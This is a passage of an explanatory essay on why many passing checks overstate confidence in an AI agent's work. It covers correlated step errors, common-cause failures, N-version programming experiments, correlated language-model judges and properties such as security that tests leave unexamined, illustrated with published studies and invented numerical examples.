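Lin and colleagues compared the share of attempts with no errors to the share predicted by multiplying step accuracies. An agent using the model Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, with up to 50 steps per attempt. The benchmark includes an expert planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as right if it did not increase that number. Multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49.0% of attempts would have no errors up to that point, but the actual share was 62.2%. By step 50, the predicted share had fallen to 13.9% and the actual share to 27.4%.

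Part of the gap could exist because some tasks are easier than others. The agent had attempted each task about four times, so attempts at the same task could also be compared. This comparison still showed a small correlation of 0.035 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.067) between getting a step right and having made no earlier error. Two stricter definitions of a right step gave correlations of 0.18 and 0.40. Llama-3.1-8B showed clear positive correlations only under the stricter definitions.

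The gap was larger in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on simulated web services. A typical subtask is to renew an expired login and then fetch a reading. The models passed 74.4% of chains of 20 such subtasks, whereas multiplying their pass rates on the separate subtasks predicted 41.4%. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on separate subtasks and was predicted to pass about 35% of the long chains, but it passed 72.7%.

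This is weaker evidence of association than it looks. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier results that later ones depended on. A chain could therefore pass despite an error in an earlier subtask, whereas the product rule counts any error as a failure.

One reason errors occur together is that one error can cause others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

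The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Even very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 showed this effect, though they were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record had no errors. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, harder questions can't have caused the difference. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so newer reasoning models may not have this problem on simple tasks.

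When one error causes others, the later errors don't reduce the chance that all steps are right, because the first error has already ruled that out. They do reduce the average accuracy of the later steps, so multiplying the average accuracies of all the steps gives an estimate of that chance that is much too low. As an invented example, suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time until its first error and 80% of the time after that. The chance of 40 right steps is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, while the product of the 40 average accuracies is about 17%.

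Accuracy can decline during a run even if a first error becomes no more likely, because an early error can make later steps fail too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the risk of failure rises. But agents in the study rarely recovered from an error, so many of the late steps belonged to runs that had already gone wrong.

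Another problem with studies that only observe agents is that difficult work produces both the earlier error and the later one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent using GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, and notes that task difficulty may explain part of such differences. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. When an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too, although an unusual call is not necessarily wrong.

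### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Researchers have studied whether an agent that starts well is less likely to fail later, using data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a person would need for them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is roughly constant for each minute of that time. If so, a good start gives the owner no reason to worry less about the last steps than the first. Doubling the length of a task would also square the chance of success, just as doubling the number of equally reliable steps does under the product rule.

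In February 2026, Ord abandoned this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, and it implied a falling risk for every model.

That conclusion doesn't follow, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. Agents fail most of the hard tasks within 20 steps, so the runs that survive are mostly on easy ones, and their average risk at the next step is 2.2%. No task has become safer. (The mixture is also another case in which the product rule is too low. The average risk of 5.5% gives a 32% chance of completing 20 steps, but the true chance is 47%.)

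Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed would be the square of the chance that one does. If agents always solved some tasks and never solved others, the two chances would be equal. The agreement between runs therefore shows how much tasks differ in difficulty, and Zhao used it to estimate how risk changes within a task. Zhao found no sign that the risk falls for any model, but cautions that this doesn't rule it out.

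For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, including o3 and GPT-5, the estimates pointed to a rising risk. The evidence in the newer release was less consistent, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. A rising estimate could also mean that longer tasks are harder for agents than you would expect from the human times. Either way, the owner has no good reason to assume that the last ten steps are safer because the first thirty went well.

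These studies suggest that the product rule is more likely to give too low a figure than too high a one, if the confidence in each step is accurate. That accuracy matters more than whether the steps are dependent. With 98.9% for every step, no pattern of dependence could bring the chance that all are right below 57%, whereas four hard steps brought it down to 6%. In a smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model answered chains of four questions and stated its confidence in each answer. Errors were correlated on only one type of chain, and there the model's overconfidence about single answers distorted the combined figure about ten times as much as the correlation did.

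### Why a chain looks safer than it is

Few people would guess that 40 steps, each with a 98.9% chance of being right, have only a 65% chance of all being right. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) studied this kind of misjudgment by offering people a choice of bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of success was 0.9⁷, or 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw.

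People made the opposite mistake when one success was enough. They preferred the single draw to a bet with a 52% chance of winning, which required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), explained both results as anchoring. People start from the probability of success on one draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough for the number of draws.

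The bets differed by only two percentage points, so choosing the wrong one cost very little, and the choices don't show how far off people's estimates were. But the draws were independent and everyone knew the odds, whereas the owner knows neither the odds for each step nor how the steps are related. The owner therefore has a harder problem, with an equally tempting anchor.

David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) introduced a philosophical version of the same problem. An author believes every statement in a book but also expects the book to contain mistakes, because readers found some in earlier books. These beliefs cannot all be true. If the book has 300 independent statements and the author is 99% sure of each, the author should be 95% sure that the book contains an error.

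Philosophers disagree about which assumption to reject. Henry Kyburg, who had raised a similar problem about lotteries, rejected the rule that someone who rationally believes each of several statements should also believe that all of them are true. But people combine beliefs all the time in ordinary reasoning, so anyone who rejects the rule has to say when combining them is safe.

Another reply is to speak only of degrees of confidence. A person can consistently be 99% confident of each of 300 statements and 5% confident that all of them are true. Critics object that people also simply believe things, and that this reply doesn't explain those beliefs. Hannes Leitgeb proposed in 2014 that an author who publishes a book is committed only to the claim that the vast majority of its statements are true.

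The 40 passes strongly support a claim of Leitgeb's kind, such as that at least 38 of the 40 steps are right. If the steps are independent and each has a 98.9% chance of being right, the owner can be 99% confident in that claim. But a program with two wrong steps can still give wrong answers, and the owner should be only 65% confident that all 40 steps are right.

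## Checks that miss the same errors

The owner's third premise was that one check will catch what another misses, so weak checks would do little harm if there were enough of them. The premise holds when several checks examine the same claim and their misses are independent.

In another invented example, the agent has an 80% chance of having read the company's specification correctly. If it misread the specification, for example by counting refunds in "net sales", each of ten checks has a 50% chance of missing the error. These checks are redundant, meaning that any one of them could expose the same error. For simplicity, a correct reading always passes all ten.

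Out of 10,000 such programs, 8,000 are based on a correct reading and 2,000 on a misreading. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten checks miss a misreading is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. About two of the 2,000 misread programs pass all ten checks, so confidence in the reading after ten passes is 8,000 / 8,002, or 99.98%.

In general, if *d* is the doubt before the checks and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are their false-pass rates, then

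doubt after *n* passes = *d* *f*₁*f*₂…*f*ₙ / (1 − *d* + *d* *f*₁*f*₂…*f*ₙ)

People sometimes shorten this to "multiply the doubts", which gives the wrong answer if they multiply the doubts that remain after each check. In this example, one check leaves a doubt of 11.1%. Multiplying 11.1% by itself gives 1.2% for two checks instead of the correct 5.9%, because it counts the agent's 80% record twice instead of once.

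### When the checks inherit the error

Now suppose that the agent wrote all ten checks itself. If it misread the specification, there is a 40% chance that it built the misreading into every check, so that they always pass. In the other 60% of cases, each check works as before and misses the error half the time. The chance that a misread program passes *n* checks is then

P(*n* passes | misread) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ

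Of the 2,000 misread programs, 800 pass all ten checks because the checks contain the same mistake, and about one more passes by luck. Confidence falls to 8,000 / 8,801, or 90.9%, and further checks add almost nothing:

| Checks passed | Confidence if misses are independent | Confidence with a 40% chance of a shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 90.5% |
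| 10 | 99.98% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 90.9% |

The misreading is a common cause, a single fault or misunderstanding that makes several checks miss the same error. If *c* is the chance that all the checks miss an error for this reason, passing them can multiply the odds by at most 1 / *c*, however many checks there are. Here *c* is 0.4, so the odds can rise from 4 to 1 to at most 10 to 1. Even a thousand such checks can raise the odds no further than a single check that catches 60% of misreadings would.

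Reducing *c* raises this ceiling. If the chance of a shared misreading were 4%, the ceiling would be 100 to 1, or 99%. Making each check stricter doesn't raise it, because a strict test of the wrong definition still passes.

Engineers meet the same problem in safety equipment. A plant may have two valves that can each shut off a pipe, but one maintenance error can disable both. The usual way to calculate the risk is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define the beta factor, β, as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose each valve develops hidden failures at a rate λ, and a technician tests both valves at intervals of τ. The average chance that neither works when needed is approximately

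[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term covers separate failures, and the second covers those with a shared cause. If λτ is 0.02 and β is 5%, the first term is 0.00012 and the second is 0.0005, so shared causes account for one failure in twenty but about four fifths of the risk. Rausand and Lundteigen also analyze a system that needs two of its three components to work. Only the first term changes, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component.

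Engineers usually use small values for β. A 37-question checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers, the computers that decide whether to act, and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. An older checklist gives values from 0.1% to 30%. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests 10% as a presumably conservative value for a first calculation.

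In the invented example, β is much higher, at 57%, because a single check misses 70% of misreadings and common causes account for 40 of those 70 percentage points. If β were 10% and the miss rate were the same, the ceiling would be 98.3% instead of 90.9%.

A high β is plausible for an agent that tests its own work. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factors that expose several components to it, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. When one agent writes the code and ten tests in one session, the code and tests all come from the same model, specification and conversation. Engineers' figures for valves are therefore no reason for the owner to assume a low β.

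*DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for language models that review each other's work. As reviewers are added, the error rate falls toward a floor set by the correlation between them. On short Python problems, going from one reviewer to three raised the system's accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8% and took about 2.6 times as much computation.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

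Errors can coincide even if nobody copies anyone else's mistake. N-version programming was an attempt to avoid this. Several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to wear out independently. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that independence does not immediately follow for software, whose failures come from design faults. Some engineers also proposed checking one version against a second and treating agreement as evidence that the output was right.

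Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

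Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. Knight and Leveson attribute this fault to a poor understanding of geometry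 rather than to the specification.

Even a small overlap in failures can remove most of the benefit of a vote. In the published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input just under 2% of the time, which is within the range of β for logic solvers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that groups of three programs voting by majority failed 19 times less often than single programs. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

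### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They called the programming process casual, considered 200 acceptance tests too few, and argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

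Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's, and it too had rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

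One of the objections does matter for checking. Knight and Leveson counted a coincident failure whenever several programs were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. They point out that a system that must produce an answer fails either way. But someone using one program to check another would notice the difference, so the 1,255 inputs include some on which a comparison could have exposed the error.

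The choice of problem may also have made the result more extreme. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the launch program combines many conditions with a logical OR, so a wrong value for one condition makes no difference if another is already true. Errors in different programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, those for which the other conditions are false. Bishop estimates that this masking alone could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as common as independence predicts. It can't explain the NASA result, though, because little masking was possible in those programs.

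Better methods seem to reduce shared faults. Bishop describes a later experiment that followed the critics' approach and found no specification-related faults after acceptance testing. On average, its groups of three programs were about 13 times as reliable as a single program, or 58 times counting the voting system's error correction. In the NASA data, Littlewood and colleagues found gains from about two to 64 times, depending on which simulated sensors had failed.

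Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may help less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result came from a single application and that other programs might behave differently.

### Forty-eight programs written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. The study used 23 models across five coding tools and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

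Of these 48 programs, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Those 21 programs form 210 pairs. In 121 of the pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different coding tools.

The most common fault was again geometric. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the programming language or the model didn't reliably prevent the mistake.

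Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one exceptionally bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Voting easily removes errors that only one program makes, and it does much less about an error that many of the voters make.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, offered an explanation that requires no contact between programmers. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that particular input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

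P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so when difficulty varies, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Two students who take an exam in separate rooms are both likely to get the hardest question wrong.

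The same argument applies to checks, with errors in place of inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of an agent's errors are obvious and half are subtle. Each check misses 10% of obvious errors and 90% of subtle ones, so it misses 50% overall. Two such checks both miss an error 41% of the time, and ten all miss it 17% of the time. If the checks missed errors independently, those figures would be 25% and 0.1%.

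Additional checks keep helping in this case, because each has a small chance of catching a subtle error. Their benefit is limited when some errors would escape every check of this kind, as with the 40% of misreadings that the agent built into all its tests.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989. As Bishop explains, they realized that what is difficult may depend on how the work is done. If two programs come from different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty, the formula becomes

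P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different kinds of check can together miss fewer errors than independent checks would. Suppose a second kind of check misses 90% of the errors the first kind usually catches and only 10% of those the first kind usually misses. By itself, it is no better than the first kind, since it also misses half of all errors. But a pair with one check of each kind misses only 9% of errors, compared with 25% for two independent checks and 41% for two checks of the same kind.

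Different methods won't usually complement each other this well. Still, a mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two same-method pairs, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative. Bishop also gives a real example of negative dependence, from nuclear reactor protection programs. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and a similar fault in another could only produce a wrong 0, so the two never failed together.

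Errors in different C compilers may be nearly independent. One research group spent almost three years generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. The group reported 300 bugs but never saw two independently developed compilers produce the same wrong result. A likely reason is that most of these bugs were deep in the optimizer, the part of a compiler that makes programs faster, where each compiler represents the program differently and its developers face different problems. The launch program's difficulties, by contrast, came from the task itself, which every programmer had to understand.

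The comparison would have missed any error that all the compilers made, so it can't rule out shared errors. But it suggests that a second program is more likely to expose a mistake in how the agent stores rows than to expose a misunderstanding of net sales.

### Tests written after the code

An agent may write worse tests for its own code because it has already seen the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on programming tasks from three benchmarks. Each model first wrote ten solutions to every task, and the researchers collected the wrong ones.

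The researchers then had each model write tests in two ways. In one, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation in which it had supposedly just written the faulty code. In the other, it saw only the task description. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. The second method was better for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

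Both rates are low partly because of how Konstantinou and colleagues selected the faults. They discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task. An ordinary collection of errors would probably give higher detection rates. But both methods were tested on the same faults, so the selection can't by itself explain the difference between their rates.

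Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code's lines they ran explained why the models' tests found fewer faults when the models had seen the code than when they worked from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question and revise them after seeing the code, and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set still found fewer faults. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code didn't close the gap.

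The expected answers are a more likely explanation. They belong to a test's oracle, the part that decides whether an output is right. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the other tests did, yet detected it more often. This suggests that a model shown faulty code tends to write tests that reach the fault but accept the wrong output. Giving models the task description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, so they apparently relied more on what the code did than on what it was supposed to do.

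For faults this hard, even the better method provides little evidence. If correct code always passed, passing tests written after the code would multiply the odds that the code is right by 1.16, and passing tests written from the description would multiply them by 1.33. The measure does not account for tests that wrongly reject correct code, which would waste the owner's time.

### How many judges a panel is worth

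Another common approach is to have several language models judge the same work and trust the majority verdict. The justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows.

Language models don't err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, but a judge that makes the same mistake will still approve the wrong answer.

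Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers to grade other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

Researchers can express the loss as an effective number of judges. If *k* judges have equal error rates and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average error rate varies as much as that of

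*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at zero, this is simply *k*. With any positive ρ, it can never exceed 1 / ρ, so correlation again sets a ceiling.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could raise that to at most about 2.6.

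When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The match with the 90.9% ceiling in the invented example is a coincidence.) All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Many of these items are ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

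*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied panels of judges that choose between two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A second panel, of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, was equivalent to 1.4. These three models were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product data for online shops and were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges.

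| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Models and prompts for checking product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number measures how much independent information a panel provides, not how often it is right. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of 11 had the highest effective number on that set of questions, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. The small models added independent votes that were often wrong. A large panel can still be worth having despite the correlation. The one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members.

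Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 questions and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses to another. On one type of question, the preference was significant in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one observation. On mathematics questions, the choice between these methods made little difference.

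### What makes checks more independent

The most useful change is often to check against a different source of truth. Bishop describes an experiment in which three teams wrote a program for shutting down a reactor. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 faults that did not come from the specification, but only two of the 12 that did. A test based on a flawed specification has the same flaw. In another project, with experienced programmers, all the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. For the wholesale company, the accountant's figures for last year would be a different source.

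Using a different method also helps, as Littlewood and Miller's model implies, but only if the difference changes which errors the check can detect. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the family reduced shared errors more than changing the prompt. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel, judges with different prompts shared errors as much as judges with the same prompt. The correlation was 0.42 for pairs of frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 for pairs of one frontier model and one small open model. A program's owner could also use a check that involves no language model, such as recalculating a month's totals in a spreadsheet.

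The checker should also decide what the right answer is before seeing the work. Konstantinou and colleagues' results support writing tests from the task description before the code exists, or in a separate session. Likewise, the accountant should calculate net sales before looking at the program's answer.

None of this guarantees that the checks fail independently, and proving that they do is difficult. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of misreadings get past every check, the owner would need to test the checks on about 300 known misreadings and have at least one check catch each of them. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separate versions fail independently.

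But one partly independent check can raise confidence more than many dependent ones. After the agent's ten passes in the invented example, confidence that it read the specification correctly was 90.9%, and another 990 tests of the same kind would leave it there. Suppose the accountant's comparison would catch 80% of misreadings, including those the agent built into its own tests. If the figures match, that check raises confidence to 98%.

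## Properties that no check examines

The owner's fourth premise was that the checks examine everything that matters. This can be false because the checks test a required property too weakly, which structural coverage and mutation scores are meant to measure, or because no check tests the property. A missing check is harder to notice than a weak one, since a report of 40 passes lists only what the agent tested.

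### Splitting the overall claim

Suppose the checks address some of the required properties, such as correct answers to ordinary queries, and ignore the rest, such as security. By the chain rule,

P(everything holds) = P(examined properties hold) × P(the rest hold | examined properties hold)

Passed checks can push the first factor, the probability that the examined properties hold, close to 1. They don't change the second factor, the probability that the other properties also hold when the examined ones do.

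Suppose 1,000 companies order similar programs. In 800 of the programs, ordinary queries return the right answers, and 240 of those 800 also keep customer data secure. Of the 200 programs that give wrong answers, 20 are secure. Before any tests, a program therefore has an 80% chance of answering correctly, a 26% chance of being secure and a 24% chance of both. If the tests check only ordinary queries, and do so perfectly, exactly the 800 correct programs pass. A pass then removes all doubt about those queries, but it raises confidence that the program is secure only from 26% to 30%. Confidence that the program is both correct and secure is therefore also 30%.

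A closer relation between the two properties wouldn't help much here. Even if all 260 secure programs were among the 800, a pass would raise confidence in security only to 260 / 800, or 32.5%. Passing a perfect test can multiply confidence in an unexamined property by at most 1/p, where p is the probability that the work would pass. So the better an agent already is at the examined properties, the less a pass can raise confidence in any other property.

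### Why checks gather on easy properties

A test that a query returns 12 particular rows needs one input and one expected answer. It runs in a fraction of a second, involves a small part of the program and can be scored automatically. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives similar reasons for the popularity of automatic scoring in benchmarks: the tests are reusable and quick, and nobody has to review the work by hand. It contrasts these tests with documentation, which is hard to test automatically because it is prose.

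Many of the owner's other requirements are harder to test, as these invented examples show:

| Property | Example for the company's program | Why a quick test is hard to write |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of invalid input | It rejects an order for −5 boxes | Someone has to think of the ways in which input can be wrong |
| Security | No customer can read another's orders | Surviving one attack doesn't rule out others |
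| Maintainability | A new programmer can change the tax rate in one place | It depends on future changes and on judgment |
| Fitness for purpose | The monthly report helps the owner decide what to restock | The specification may not mention that purpose |
| No side effects | Printing an invoice leaves the stock figures alone | A test would have to inspect everything the code should not touch |

Two of these properties require that something never happens, which no single example can show. For instance, a test showing that a query works on one input does not rule out that some query leaks data.

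Tests can also check an easier property than the one they seem to support. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to speed up software and that the projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Such tests may still confirm that the new code gives the right answers, but passing them is no evidence that it is faster. When the researchers measured the speed of 30 accepted changes, nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

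### A C compiler that accepted invalid programs

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks in early 2026 for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the database SQLite and the game Doom. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs that developers use to test production compilers.

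Zhao and colleagues then ran this compiler on the C task in *SpecBench*, which had not been used to develop it. The compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 single-feature tests but only 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. Of the held-out tests, 88 combine several features, 150 come from the torture suite, and 61 contain invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

Almost the whole gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted. For example, it compiled a call that gives three arguments to a function with two parameters, and a line that stores the word "hello" in a variable meant for decimal numbers. Combining features was not the problem, since the compiler passed more than 97% of those tests on valid programs. A score of 83.3% means that 50 tests failed, so the compiler must have accepted more than 40 of the 61 invalid programs.

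The torture suite checks that correct programs produce correct output, but not that incorrect programs produce errors, so neither its score nor more tests of the same kind could have revealed this fault. Building Linux, SQLite and Doom also tests the compiler on valid code, because these are finished programs that other compilers already accept.

The held-out score of 83.3% depends heavily on the mix of tests. Without the invalid programs, it would have been about 97% or higher, and with only invalid programs, a third or less. Which figure matters depends on the user. Someone who only compiles finished software may never notice the fault, but a programmer writing new code relies on the compiler to report mistakes.

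The two accounts of the compiler differ in some details. Zhao and colleagues describe 186,000 lines of code and a full pass on the torture suite, while Carlini gives 100,000 lines and 99%. The agents kept changing the compiler after Carlini's article, which may explain those differences. The disagreement about supervision is more important. Zhao and colleagues say that a person supervised the work continuously, and they conclude that careful human guidance doesn't prevent such gaps. Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention, and that most of the human effort went into designing their tests and working environment. If so, the case is better evidence of what happens when tests replace human supervision than of the limits of supervision itself.

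Carlini did not treat the passes as proof that the compiler was finished. He reports that its output ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and that its source code fell well short of an expert's. He also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, later reviewed the code. In an excerpt published by the programmer Simon Willison, Lattner judges its design, which test scores do not measure, and calls it "a competent textbook implementation".

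### Code that works but isn't secure

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often working code is also secure. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six agents to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and, separately, whether attacks on it succeeded.

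Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that worked and was secure in 25.1% of the 450 tasks. The researchers also repeated the tasks for four of the other models, with one added sentence asking for secure code. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure, given that it works | Secure, given that it works, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
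| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 25% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced working code much less often than the other models, but without the reminder its working code was about as likely to be secure as that of Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3. The reminder hardly changed how often code worked, which is what a functional test checks, but for three of the four models it greatly increased the share of working code that was secure.

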